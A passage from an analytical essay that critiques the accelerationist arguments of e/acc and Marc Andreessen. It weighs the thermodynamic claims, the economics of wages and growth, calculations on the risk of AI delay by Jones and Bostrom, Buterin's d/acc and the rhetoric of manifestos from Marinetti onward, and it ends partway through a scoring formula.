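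In *Biology and nonequilibrium*, Ruelle (2015) rederived England's general relation by a different route. He judged that it relied on serious physical ideas but thought the biological discussion needed more scrutiny. According to *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022), some people consider England's generalised second law unnecessary because the older way of accounting for entropy flowing in and out of a system is already sufficient.

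The most damaging criticism comes from Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*. He considers the simplest replicator, a molecule X that turns an ingredient A into another X. The reverse reaction needs two molecules of X, one of which helps turn the other back into A. Its rate per molecule therefore rises with the concentration of X, whereas England's formula requires a fixed rate. A lone X might also revert to A at a fixed rate, but if most copies disappeared that way, thermodynamics would require most copies to form spontaneously from A, and X would not be a replicator.

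Real replicators decay at fixed rates because they turn into something else. A dead bacterium leaves debris, and no general law connects the separate processes of growth and death. When Kolchinsky puts the observed death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, into the formula, it gives a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy per division. England's own estimate of the actual amount is 330 billion. The minimum is more than 40 billion times lower, so it places no practical limit on the cell. England's much tighter estimates of the minimum assumed that a cell falls apart one chemical bond at a time, which nobody has observed.

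### Does the universe prefer energy use?

Verdon and bayeslord rely more on England's later idea of dissipative adaptation than on the bound. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014) sets out the theory for matter that an outside force, such as sunlight or a vibrating plate, keeps pushing. Such matter should tend to pass through arrangements that are unusually good at absorbing energy from that push and giving it off as heat. It doesn't need to reproduce, so a heap of particles could come to look fitted to its surroundings without natural selection.

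England himself limited the claim in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (2015), where he warned against assuming that dissipation always increases. Sometimes, he wrote, the most likely result is "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet".

The LessWrong post *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* works through England's mathematics and finds no error. But his equation for which of two outcomes is more likely has four terms, and the energy dissipated on the way is only part of the sum. The result also depends on how much energy each state contains and how easily it could revert, and nobody can calculate either for anything as complicated as a living planet. The post compares Earth with Mercury, which has no life but absorbs and re-emits roughly as much sunlight in total, because it is smaller but closer to the Sun. Whether life arises depends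 on chemistry, which biologists would have to study anyway.

England's argument doesn't apply to the universe as a whole, because it requires an outside source of energy and nobody knows of one. If following the will of the universe meant producing as much entropy as possible, feeding planets to black holes would do it far better than building civilisations. In a comment below the post, its writer imagines a civilisation that uses all the energy of the Milky Way. By preventing a single collision between two ordinary black holes, it would avert more entropy than it could produce in three trillion years.

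Even a correct prediction wouldn't establish what anyone should do, and Land's argument had the same gap. In a comment on Verdon's notes, one reader told a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nitrogen and phosphorus to nourish younger organisms. If Verdon replies that he values intelligence and growth, his argument no longer depends on the physics.

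Verdon and bayeslord are even less convincing when they write that nobody need fear highly intelligent machines without consciousness, because evolution would put such "zombies" at a disadvantage against conscious minds. They offer no evidence, and bacteria, which as far as anyone knows are not conscious, have outlasted most other forms of life.

### Fisher's theorem and the market

Verdon and bayeslord have another argument for free markets, from biology. They cite the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930, and conclude that a society must keep up its variety in order to keep adapting. A simple version is easy to derive. Let p_i be the share of type i in a population, f_i its growth rate and f̄ the average growth rate. Types that grow faster than average gain share:

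dp_i/dt = p_i(f_i − f̄)

Multiplying each change in share by f_i and adding them up gives the change in the average:

df̄/dt = Σ p_i(f_i − f̄)² = the variance of f

Verdon is right that a more varied population adapts faster. If firms making up half the economy grow by 2 per cent a year and the rest grow by 6 per cent, average growth is 4 per cent, and it initially rises by 0.04 percentage points a year as the faster firms become a larger part of the economy. If the two halves grow by 0 and 8 per cent instead, average growth is still 4 per cent at first but rises four times as fast.

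The equation gives less support to the rest of Verdon's case. Selection uses up variety, so once the faster-growing firms have taken over, the variance is zero and improvement stops unless somebody invents something new. An unregulated market might therefore end in a monopoly, and a government that breaks it up might restore the variety Verdon wants. Fisher also counted only variation that offspring inherit. The American geneticist George Price later clarified that the theorem covers only the part of the change due to selection, which a worsening environment can cancel. Fitness here means only growth, whether or not it benefits anyone.

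Selection improves a population by eliminating failures while the successes carry on. This works well for restaurants and most software, but it can't work for an AI experiment whose failure would harm everyone, because there is no second civilisation to learn from it. Verdon and bayeslord rightly warn that an error or corruption at the top of a hierarchy spreads to everything beneath it. That is at least as good a reason for having several regulators who can correct one another as for having none.

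### From technology to welfare

Andreessen's (2023) argument does not depend on this physics. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which he posted on his investment firm's website on 16 October 2023, he measures progress by what people can buy and how well they live. He takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land, who regarded humanity as the machine's temporary host, but insists that the machine "works for us".

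He believes that everything good follows from growth, which can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources have limits, so he argues that only technology can sustain growth for ever. In his account, technology raises productivity, so people make more with less. Prices then fall, wages rise, and customers spend the money they save on new things, which creates jobs for the people who make them.

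Much of this is true over the long run. Around 1800 the average newborn could expect to live about 30 years, compared with over 70 now. No society has managed that without modern technology. But the demographer Samuel Preston found in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 per cent of the world's gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Most of the gain came from advances such as vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides, which reached even countries that stayed poor. Andreessen can fairly count these as evidence for technology, but they are weaker evidence for markets, because governments and international agencies paid for many of the campaigns.

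Andreessen also wants energy and intelligence to drive each other's growth "to infinity", but thermodynamics limits how much energy people can use on Earth without overheating it. He proposes to raise everyone to the American level of energy use and then multiply that by 1,000. Americans use nearly 9 kilowatts each, so for 8.3 billion people the total would be about 73,000 terawatts, compared with the roughly 120,000 terawatts Earth absorbs from the Sun. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it comes from coal or nuclear fusion, and this much would warm the planet by some 30 degrees Celsius. He expects people to settle other planets eventually, and most of the extra energy would have to be used there.

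How much growth AI will bring is very uncertain. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) collect forecasts that range from marginal effects on output, through a few per cent over a decade, to explosive growth, along with one of human extinction. They point out that the low estimates consider only models about as capable as GPT-4, which makes those estimates look badly out of date. They belong to the post-growth school, which wants rich countries to stop pursuing growth. They object above all to accelerationists' faith that markets will steer the technology well, and doubt that extra income does much for people whose needs are met. Surveys don't really support that doubt, since reported life satisfaction usually keeps rising with income. But each doubling of income adds about the same amount of satisfaction, so a rich person needs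 a far larger raise than a poor one to gain as much.

### Nordhaus and Hayek

Andreessen argues that innovation mostly benefits people other than the innovators, citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. The figure matches Nordhaus's 2004 paper on the American economy from 1948 to 2001, which estimated that producers kept 2.2 per cent of the total gains from new technology, while consumers received most of the rest through lower prices.

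Andreessen concludes that technological innovation is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio", which claims more than Nordhaus showed. Nordhaus estimated an average over half a century, so a company that dominates its market could keep a much larger share of the gains. He also compared innovators' profits with the total gains from higher productivity, without subtracting harms to people outside the market. His estimate would therefore count the benefit of a power station's cheap electricity but not the harm if the station poisoned a river. Nordhaus has addressed such harms in other work, winning the Nobel prize for including the damage from climate change in models of growth, and he has long argued for a carbon tax.

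Andreessen's case against planning draws on Friedrich Hayek, who argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which boat is sailing half-empty, but no ministry could collect such facts in time. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without anyone having to collect it. Verdon and bayeslord reach a similar view from the mathematics of chaotic systems, which no controller can observe fully or predict for long.

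Hayek's argument is strong against a government that tries to set every price and output. Andreessen stretches it when he writes that the centre "knows nothing". Hayek allowed in the same essay that a body of well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, though he added that choosing them would be difficult. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he accepted rules that ban certain poisons or limit working hours, and he recognised that prices don't restrain a factory's smoke. Whether a powerful AI model can help somebody make a weapon is closer to a scientific question than to one of local knowledge like the shipper's, and a buyer can learn little about it from the model's price. Still, Hayek's warning applies to any regulator who wants to decide which uses of AI are worthwhile, because the users do have that knowledge.

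### Will wages rise?

Andreessen says markets set wages according to workers' marginal productivity, the extra output that one more worker adds. He argues that technology therefore raises wages by raising productivity, and that 300 years of history prove it.

However, productivity in his second step usually means output per worker, which is a different quantity. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60 per cent of it, so wages total 60. New machines raise output to 120 but take over so many tasks that labour's share falls to 45 per cent. The same number of workers now earn 54 in total. Output per worker has risen by a fifth, but wages have fallen by a tenth. With output at 120, labour's share must be at least 50 per cent to keep wages from falling.

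Wages in industrial countries have risen enormously over 300 years, as Andreessen says, but some workers have gone decades without sharing much of the gain from new technology. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that between 1780 and 1840 British output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by only 12 per cent, so a spinner could spend a lifetime seeing little of the gain. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo attributed between 50 and 70 per cent of the change in America's wage structure over four decades to the automation of tasks that certain groups used to do. Some of the men without a high-school diploma in their study earned less in real terms than their predecessors had in 1980.

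Early evidence on generative AI's effect on jobs and pay was mixed. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to payroll records and reported in 2025 that chatbots had changed earnings and hours by less than 1 per cent. That year Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 per cent relative to other workers, mostly without a fall in pay. Neither study covers the AI agents of late 2026, which can do far more of a job by themselves.

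Andreessen also argues that people will have jobs whatever machines can do. He relies on David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, by which even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some work to others. The principle does imply that hiring a person makes sense at some wage, but that wage might be too low to live on. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to some 3 million by 1960, because the work they could still do no longer paid for their feed. Unlike horses, people vote and can own shares in the machines. Andreessen rejects a basic income, which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals", though Milton Friedman, whom he lists among the patron saints of techno-optimism, proposed a version of one.

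### What a year of delay costs

"We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives", Andreessen writes, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The accusation aside, he has a serious point. Around 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI led to cures, people who might have lived would die with each year of delay, and their deaths would be as real as deaths from an accident.

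The word "murder" is still wrong, because murderers intend to kill and people who want to slow AI generally want to prevent deaths. By Andreessen's standard, an investor who funded a photo-sharing app instead of cancer research would also be a murderer. And developers who rushed out a system that killed people would be at least as much to blame.

The useful question is how many lives a delay costs and how many it might save. Here is an illustration. Suppose that one year's delay costs 6 million lives, a tenth of all annual deaths, and that 8.3 billion people are alive. Extinction would kill all of them. The delay breaks even if it reduces the chance of extinction by

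6 million ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 0.0007

or about 0.07 percentage points. The assumed cost matters a lot:

| Lives lost through a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk at which delay breaks even |
|---|---|
| 600,000 | 0.007 percentage points |
| 6 million | 0.07 percentage points |
| 60 million | 0.7 percentage points |

Somebody who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5 per cent should accept the delay in the middle row if it removes more than about a seventieth of that risk. Somebody who puts it at 0.05 per cent should refuse, because even removing all of the risk wouldn't be enough. So people who share the same values can still disagree about a pause. Most of the disagreement is about the size of the risk and how much of it a delay would remove, and nobody can measure either well.

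Several refinements favour delay. Many of the people that new medicines save are old, and if they gain 15 years each while the average person alive has about 45 left, the break-even point falls to about 0.024 percentage points. Delaying models by a year could also delay cures by less than a year, because drugs still have to pass clinical trials and a government could slow the training of the most powerful systems without restricting medical software. Counting future generations lowers the break-even point much further.

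Other considerations favour speed. A delay might not reduce the risk, for example if safety researchers need advanced models to study, or if work continues in secret. AI might also reduce other dangers, such as pandemics. And the harm done by caution is easy to overlook, since deaths for lack of an uninvented drug don't make the news. Medicine has seen harm from both haste and caution. The American official Frances Kelsey held up approval of the sedative thalidomide in 1960 and 1961, while it was causing severe malformations in thousands of babies abroad. Similar caution by regulators has also kept useful drugs from patients for years.

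### Jones on growth against survival

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, models economic growth and the risk of human extinction together in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). In his simplest example, AI raises living standards by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent annual chance of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to run the AI before switching it off and keeping the gains.

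Jones assumes that people today value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI then brings a gain worth 10 per cent of a year's consumption and a loss worth 6 per cent (1 per cent of six times consumption), so they should continue. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to extra consumption. They should stop when it is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the gain and the loss are then equal.

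How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their well-being, they should run AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value falls faster, as many economists think realistic (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be about 57 per cent richer and would have run a roughly 4 per cent risk of extinction.

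Andreessen's argument therefore depends heavily on his claim that human wants are infinite. Someone who would take a large gamble with everyone's life for a fiftyfold increase in consumption probably isn't imagining more of the same goods. Jones also considers AI that lengthens lives, and in that case people should accept much more risk, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does, and the gamble is then years of life against years of life. This makes medicine, which takes up little of the manifesto, a better argument for acceleration than abundance.

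In a 2025 paper Jones asked how much a society should spend on making AI safer, an option missing from a debate about whether to go faster or slower. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. By similar reasoning, Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk could be justified, even if future generations count for nothing.

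### Bostrom's two answers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given very different answers about timing, depending on whose lives he counts. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003) he counted everyone who might ever live, including the huge populations that could one day settle other galaxies. Because extinction would prevent all of these lives, while delay would prevent only some, though still an enormous number, he calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

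Nick Bostrom's "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026) considers only the interests of people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone alive today will eventually die of something. If AI kept people at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years on average. A person with 40 years left would then gain years of life, on average, by accepting any risk of death below 97 per cent. In many of his models, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

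The 97 per cent figure comes from assuming that 1,400 years of life are 35 times as good as 40, and that the alternative to launching now is never launching. Few people would take that bet for themselves, let alone for their children. The threshold is much lower if the alternative is to launch ten years later, after more safety work, because the young could have most of the benefit either way. The old and the sick have the strongest reason to hurry, and Andreessen's talk of lives lost is an argument on their behalf.

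### Buterin and defence first

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to Andreessen in the essay "My techno-optimism" (November 2023). He agrees that technology has done far more good than harm and that delaying it is usually very harmful. But he thinks AI is different from earlier inventions because it could produce minds that displace humans as the most capable species. He also fears that it will concentrate power in a government or a company.

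Vitalik Buterin proposes d/acc, in which the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. It would first speed up the technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. His examples include cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines against pandemics, secure software and encryption against hacking, and tools that help the public judge what is true. If these come before the dangerous capabilities, society can handle more progress later.

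This changes the delay calculation, because a government can reduce risk by speeding up some technologies without holding everything back. But it isn't always possible to tell defence from attack. A program that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, and research on vaccines can teach people about viruses. Markets also tend to supply too little defence. The owner of an office pays for clean air, but much of the benefit goes to people whom the workers would otherwise have infected. Somebody therefore has to choose what to subsidise, and Verdon and Andreessen distrust such choices.

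Buterin went further in a January 2025 sequel, where he favoured making the people who build and use AI legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he suggested building controls into AI hardware so that the world could cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Such controls are much harder for an accelerationist to accept than air filters.

### The race with China

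All these calculations assume that somebody can decide how fast AI develops. Accelerationists often reply that no single country can. In the manifesto, Andreessen warns that democracies with weak technology lose to their "autocratic rivals". Four months earlier, in "Why AI Will Save the World", he had called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all.

The argument describes a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the United States and China would both prefer a slower, safer race to a fast one, but each most fears being slow while the other is fast. Each then speeds up whatever it expects the other to do, and they end up in the fast race that neither wanted. Even an American who favours caution can accept this reasoning, which makes it more persuasive than appeals to growth. If China would use a decisive lead to dominate other countries, an American pause that China ignored could be worse than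 no pause.

This argument supports less speed than accelerationists claim, however. A country that is a year ahead can spend several months on safety without losing its lead, and it could widen that lead by restricting chip exports or guarding its models against theft. If the danger is that a badly designed system escapes control, it threatens China and the United States alike, wherever it was built, so there is no advantage in building it first. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a contest in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016). Each team could skimp on safety to go faster, and the danger rose with the number of teams and, more surprisingly, with how much they knew about one another's progress.

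Countries can also escape the trap by signing an agreement, if each can check that the other is keeping it. This was possible for nuclear missiles, which satellites could count. Large data centres are also hard to hide, since they need as much electricity as a city. Software is much easier to hide, and as algorithms improve, a secret project needs less hardware. A treaty that would be easy to check today might therefore be much harder to check in a few years.

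## Manifestos, named enemies and self-fulfilling predictions

Neither Marinetti nor Andreessen estimated the harm that speed would cause. Both wrote manifestos, a political form that Marinetti turned into a method of publicity.

In mid-February 1909 Marinetti travelled from Milan to Paris, took a room at the Grand Hôtel and wrote the story of the car crash as a preface to his theses. According to Monoskop, he got the text onto the front page of *Le Figaro* with the help of an old friend of his father's, a retired Egyptian minister who owned many shares in the newspaper. Marinetti also sent out copies, asked recipients for their "partial or total adherence", and printed replies in his magazine *Poesia*.

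Marinetti was at first the only Futurist, as History Today's *Publication of the Futurist Manifesto* points out. Yet in *The Founding and Manifesto of Futurism* (1909) he writes as "we" almost throughout, and he says that the oldest of the group is thirty, though he was thirty-two himself. By "we" he meant people he hoped to attract, and a year later five painters joined him and began issuing manifestos of their own.

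In July 1910 the Futurists threw leaflets from the clock tower in Venice, urging the Venetians to fill in their canals. Marinetti claimed they threw 800,000, about five for every inhabitant, which is hard to believe. From January 1910 he also hired theatres, where he and his friends read manifestos and insulted the city they were in while audiences threw vegetables at them. He wrote a manifesto on the pleasure of being booed, and in 1913 he proposed putting glue on some seats and selling others to ten people each. Furious audiences were as useful to him as friendly ones, because newspapers reported the fights and the coverage drew people to the next show.

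Andreessen posted his manifesto on his own firm's website. In a podcast the same month, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), he and Horowitz answered questions about it from users of X, formerly Twitter.

### The parts of a manifesto

Marx and Engels set the pattern for these manifestos in 1848. In the *Communist Manifesto* they describe a society in crisis, blame the bourgeoisie, declare its fall inevitable and call on workers to unite. Anyone could learn this outline from them or their many imitators, so its use by two accelerationists is poor evidence that one had read the other.

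| Part | Marinetti, 1909 | Williams and Srnicek, 2013 | E/acc, 2022–23 | Andreessen, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of decay | Italy is rotting among its museums | "the future has been cancelled" | Critics want to wreck the "techno-capital machine" | "We are being lied to" |
| Enemy | Professors, antiquarians, moralism, feminism | Neoliberalism, and "folk politics" on the left | Effective altruists and "hall monitors" | Sustainability, tech ethics, central planning, experts |
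| People addressed | The young | Leftists willing to learn modelling and data analysis | Programmers and founders on Twitter | Builders |
| Inevitability | Time and space "died yesterday" | None: post-capitalism or collapse | The engine "cannot be stopped" | The upward spiral "never ends" |
| Invitation | Bring pickaxes and set fire to the libraries | Build institutions, and find money for them | "We hope you join us" | "The water is warm" |

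The left manifesto fits this pattern least well. Williams and Srnicek divide it into 37 numbered theses, but they argue for many of them and admit that earlier experiments failed. They say that nothing good will arrive by itself and that the future "needs to be constructed", and they offer an ultimatum instead of a prophecy. In the version published by Critical Legal Thinking, they also welcome tactics they disagree with and ask for funding from governments, unions or individual donors, which Marinetti did not need because he had inherited a fortune.

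Andreessen wants technological progress to seem both inevitable and urgent. He calls for the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" to ensure that the Law of Accelerating Returns, Ray Kurzweil's rule that technological advances speed up further advances, will be fulfilled. A law of nature would hold without deliberate effort. Near the end he quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is open and not predetermined. This reasoning is poor, but it is effective for recruiting, since readers learn that they are on the winning side and that their effort still matters.

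Andreessen is also the most thorough in naming enemies. He says they are bad ideas, not bad people, and then claims that a "mass demoralization campaign" has worked against technology and life for six decades under names including existential risk, sustainability, social responsibility, trust and safety, tech ethics, risk management and de-growth. These have little in common. Trust and safety teams remove scams and child abuse images from websites, while advocates of de-growth want rich economies to shrink. Grouping them lets a reader who dislikes one feel opposed to them all. Andreessen then says that people "captured" by such ideas suffer from *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's word for the bitterness of the weak. He thus avoids answering them, much as Marinetti did by refusing to hear objections.

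The e/acc founders also named an enemy, effective altruism. In a Twitter conversation transcribed in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (diyhpl.us, 2023), Verdon recalled that effective altruism was popular and "we decided to troll them a bit". One of the founders described the alternative to their view as destroying the techno-capital machine and giving the keys to "a few hall monitors" (pupils who police corridors in American schools), an insult that turns a dispute about risk into one about temperament.

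Andreessen says that techno-optimism is a material philosophy, not a political one, and that its followers are not utopians. The day after he posted the text, Meyer (2023) disputed both claims in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The manifesto's list of enemies supports Meyer on the politics, since it includes socialism and central planning. But denying that it is political helps the manifesto welcome people from both left and right.

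Andreessen writes "We believe" more than a hundred times, as in a creed. The artist Ben Grosser made a version of the text with almost everything blacked out except words such as "growth", "more" and "markets", and it reads like a chant. This is unfair to the economic arguments, but it shows how the repetition affects a reader who doesn't stop to check them.

### From poetry to technology

In thesis 7, on beauty and struggle, Marinetti also says that no work without an aggressive character can be a masterpiece. He concludes:

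> "Poetry must be conceived as a violent attack on unknown forces"

Andreessen keeps the two sentences about beauty and masterpieces, and then writes:

> "Technology must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown"

Marinetti and Andreessen both want these forces to bow before man. Andreessen attributes the lines to "a manifesto of a different time and place" without saying which, although he lists Marinetti among the patron saints at the end. Artefacts of Writing observes that the first two sentences come straight from an English version of the thesis.

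Replacing "poetry" with "technology" changes the claim. Marinetti was telling poets how to write, though he praised real violence two theses later, and a poem can attack unknown forces without hurting anyone. Technology acts on the world, so a violent assault by technology might injure someone. The remark about masterpieces also stops making sense, because people don't judge a vaccine or a power station by how aggressive it is.

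Andreessen doesn't adopt the doctrine behind the thesis, however. He omits the praise of war, and says the ultimate moral defence of markets is that they give peaceful work to people who would otherwise raise armies. He describes markets as a game in which all sides gain, whereas Marinetti valued competition because somebody loses. He also insists that people will always be the masters of technology, while Marinetti looked forward to their merging with the motor. Andreessen mostly borrows the excitement, which makes investing in software sound like conquest. Elsewhere he calls his readers conquerors and apex predators.

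### Racing car, jungle, microchip

Marinetti describes machines as loud, dangerous and alive. He calls his friends' cars "snorting beasts" and his own a shark that revives at a caress, and he compares its steering wheel to a guillotine blade threatening his stomach. His famous racing car has pipes like snakes with explosive breath, and the reader is meant to imagine driving it.

At Warwick in the 1990s, Land and his friends favoured machines that people lose themselves in. Producers of jungle, a British dance music, cut up drum solos from old funk records on a computer and replayed them at around 160 beats a minute, in patterns that a human drummer would struggle to play. Land and his friends heard it as music that no longer kept to the body's pace. They also took images of machines that no human steers from cyberpunk, the science fiction of hackers, corporations and artificial minds in William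 Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), and from the film *The Terminator*, in which a machine comes back from the future.

Andreessen returns to the Futurists' praise of machines, celebrating the eros of "the train, the car, the electric light, the skyscraper", and then the microchip, the neural network, the rocket and the split atom. Everything in the first group already existed in 1909, when the first Futurist manifesto appeared. A chip is harder to praise this way because it sits still and its speed is invisible, so he calls AI "making sand think" and uses the rocket to convey movement.

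By the twenty-first century, accelerationists on both the left and the right were drawing their visions of the future from the past. Williams and Srnicek want to redeem the promises of the mid-twentieth-century space programmes and recover "lost possible futures". Andreessen says that people rightly glorified technology until recently, regrets that Richard Nixon's plan for 1,000 nuclear power stations came to nothing, and hopes to make the great industrialists of the past proud. Marinetti, by contrast, wanted the young to throw their elders' work away.

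### Theory as fiction, ideology as a joke

The Warwick unit mixed philosophy with invented history so that readers couldn't easily separate them. Its members published an interview with an invented Professor Barker of Miskatonic Virtual University, named after a college in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. They wrote about secret societies and wars across time in the style of academic reports. Land opens "Meltdown" with the words "The story goes like this". Robin Mackay, a student there, later recalled a conference performance in which Land lay on the floor croaking into a microphone over cut-up beats until a listener walked out, saying that some people were still Marxists. Marinetti's Futurist evenings had provoked audiences in a similar way.

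Writing in this way has a philosophical motive, because someone who thinks that human reasons are only a by-product of technocapital has little cause to appeal to readers' reason. It is also convenient, because the writer can call a claim fiction when critics say it is false, and a diagnosis when they dismiss it as fiction.

Jokes protect e/acc in the same way. Verdon's pseudonym, Beff Jezos, swaps the initials of the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and he announced the movement as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". According to The New Atlantis, several people replied to ask what e/acc was, and the political scientist Samo Burja complained that "accelerationism" had become a buzzword. But Verdon was serious about publicity. He told Baker-White (2023), in *Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?*, that anyone creating an ideology in the age of social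 media has to design it to go viral.

His best design was the tag "e/acc", which supporters added to their names or profiles. They included Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator. The tag was only five characters long, and it advertised the movement to everyone who read the account's posts. It served the same purpose as Marinetti's request for partial or total adherence, but supporters didn't have to mail a reply. The movement also had labels for its opponents, such as "decel" for anyone who wanted to slow down.

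Using the e/acc tag reveals little about a person's beliefs. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, treats e/acc as one of a series of identity labels that technologists change like fast fashion. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a supporter calls himself "more moderate in practice" but thinks the technology world needs a strong dose of rude libertarianism. He is endorsing an attitude, and many others may have done the same, in which case counting tags would overstate how many people accept the movement's thermodynamic claims.

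### Can a prediction make itself true?

Land's circle had a theory of why such writing might work. In 1995 he described hyperstition as an "element of effective culture that makes itself real", and later as a positive feedback circuit that includes culture. Unlike a superstition, which is simply a false belief, a hyperstition causes people to bring about what it describes.

The American sociologist Robert Merton had already described much of this in "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy" (1948). He imagines a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A bank that keeps a tenth of its deposits in cash can pay out a twentieth and outlast the rumour, but it fails if depositors demand a fifth at once. For Merton, a prophecy is self-fulfilling only if it is false at first and the behaviour it provokes makes it true. He also saw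 that institutions can prevent this, as American deposit insurance did by removing the reason to rush to withdraw.

A hyperstition is a self-fulfilling prediction that can start as an open fiction and that someone can spread on purpose. Both additions to the idea of a self-fulfilling prediction are reasonable. Land also writes as if the future caused the present, but living people's ideas about the future are enough to explain how such predictions come true.

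The theory is hard to test because believers remember the successes. The dates in Land's "Meltdown" converge on 2012, the year AlexNet, an image-recognition program, set off the boom in neural networks. Land did not predict AlexNet, but an admirer could claim it as a hit, just as they could have claimed a stock-market crash or a new virus if either had come that year. Fiction can also get credit for things that were happening anyway. Gibson coined the word "cyberspace" in 1982 and engineers took it up, but computers had been exchanging messages over long distances since 1969.

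Belief has the most direct effect on things that depend largely on belief, such as a bank's credit or a movement. When Verdon and his friends announced e/acc, it was a joke among four people, and it became a movement because others acted as though it was one. Belief has a less direct effect on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. It can attract money, staff and computers, but it can't make a bad algorithm work.

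Sociologists of technology have studied how predictions help bring about what they predict. In the 1990s the Dutch scholars Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described a cycle in which researchers make promises to win support, sponsors write the promises into their plans, and the researchers then have to deliver. The usual example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. By the 1990s chip makers were treating the forecast as a schedule. They published shared roadmaps of what each supplier had to achieve to meet it, and each company expected its rivals to keep up even if it fell behind. The industry gave up the joint roadmap in 2016, when shrinking transistors further had become very difficult and expensive. If the trend continued partly because firms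 had agreed to follow it, Kurzweil can't safely extend it to technologies without a roadmap.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such stories lock countries into pursuing AI, because investments require returns and promises have to be kept. This pressure does oblige governments to try, but it doesn't ensure that they succeed. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason. Fear of the project led the United States and Britain to start programmes of their own, but it ended without producing the promised machines.

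Fisher and Severini are interested in this kind of rivalry. Using historical and conceptual analysis rather than a coded sample of texts, they trace the idea of runaway progress from Henry Adams to today's AI executives. They sort writers into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", and conclude that the two camps disagree mainly about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether progress will stay exponential. They draw on the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's idea that people who believe in superhuman AI will stop at nothing to build it first. If such AI does become inevitable, they say, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed that it was.

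They also show how a belief can gain authority. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom based his expectations about timing on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini note that only 31 per cent of the people asked in the later survey replied, and that about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters. Believers were probably overrepresented, and the public then received their opinion as a finding.

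Fisher and Severini's argument about competition is plausible, but they did not measure the effect. They wrote in January 2025, when scepticism was easier to defend than it is now that AI is visibly speeding up AI research. Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy has to begin as a false one, so his model applies less the more the believers were right from the start. Companies also race for ordinary profits. The remaining claim is that firms and governments spend sooner and more because each expects the others to. Testing it would take evidence about how they decided.

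### What the discourse studies measured

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) listed 19 people with power over AI, mostly chief executives and investors, and looked for articles, blog posts and book chapters of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017. He found 32 and chose two by each of the seven people who had written most substantially, among them Andreessen, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google. He then labelled sentences for or against the techno-supremacy doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to complex social problems.

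Each text gets two scores. Let P be the number of supporting statements per 1,000 words, with the more central ones counted double, and A the same for opposing statements:

adherence = P − A

balance = min(P, A) / (P + A)

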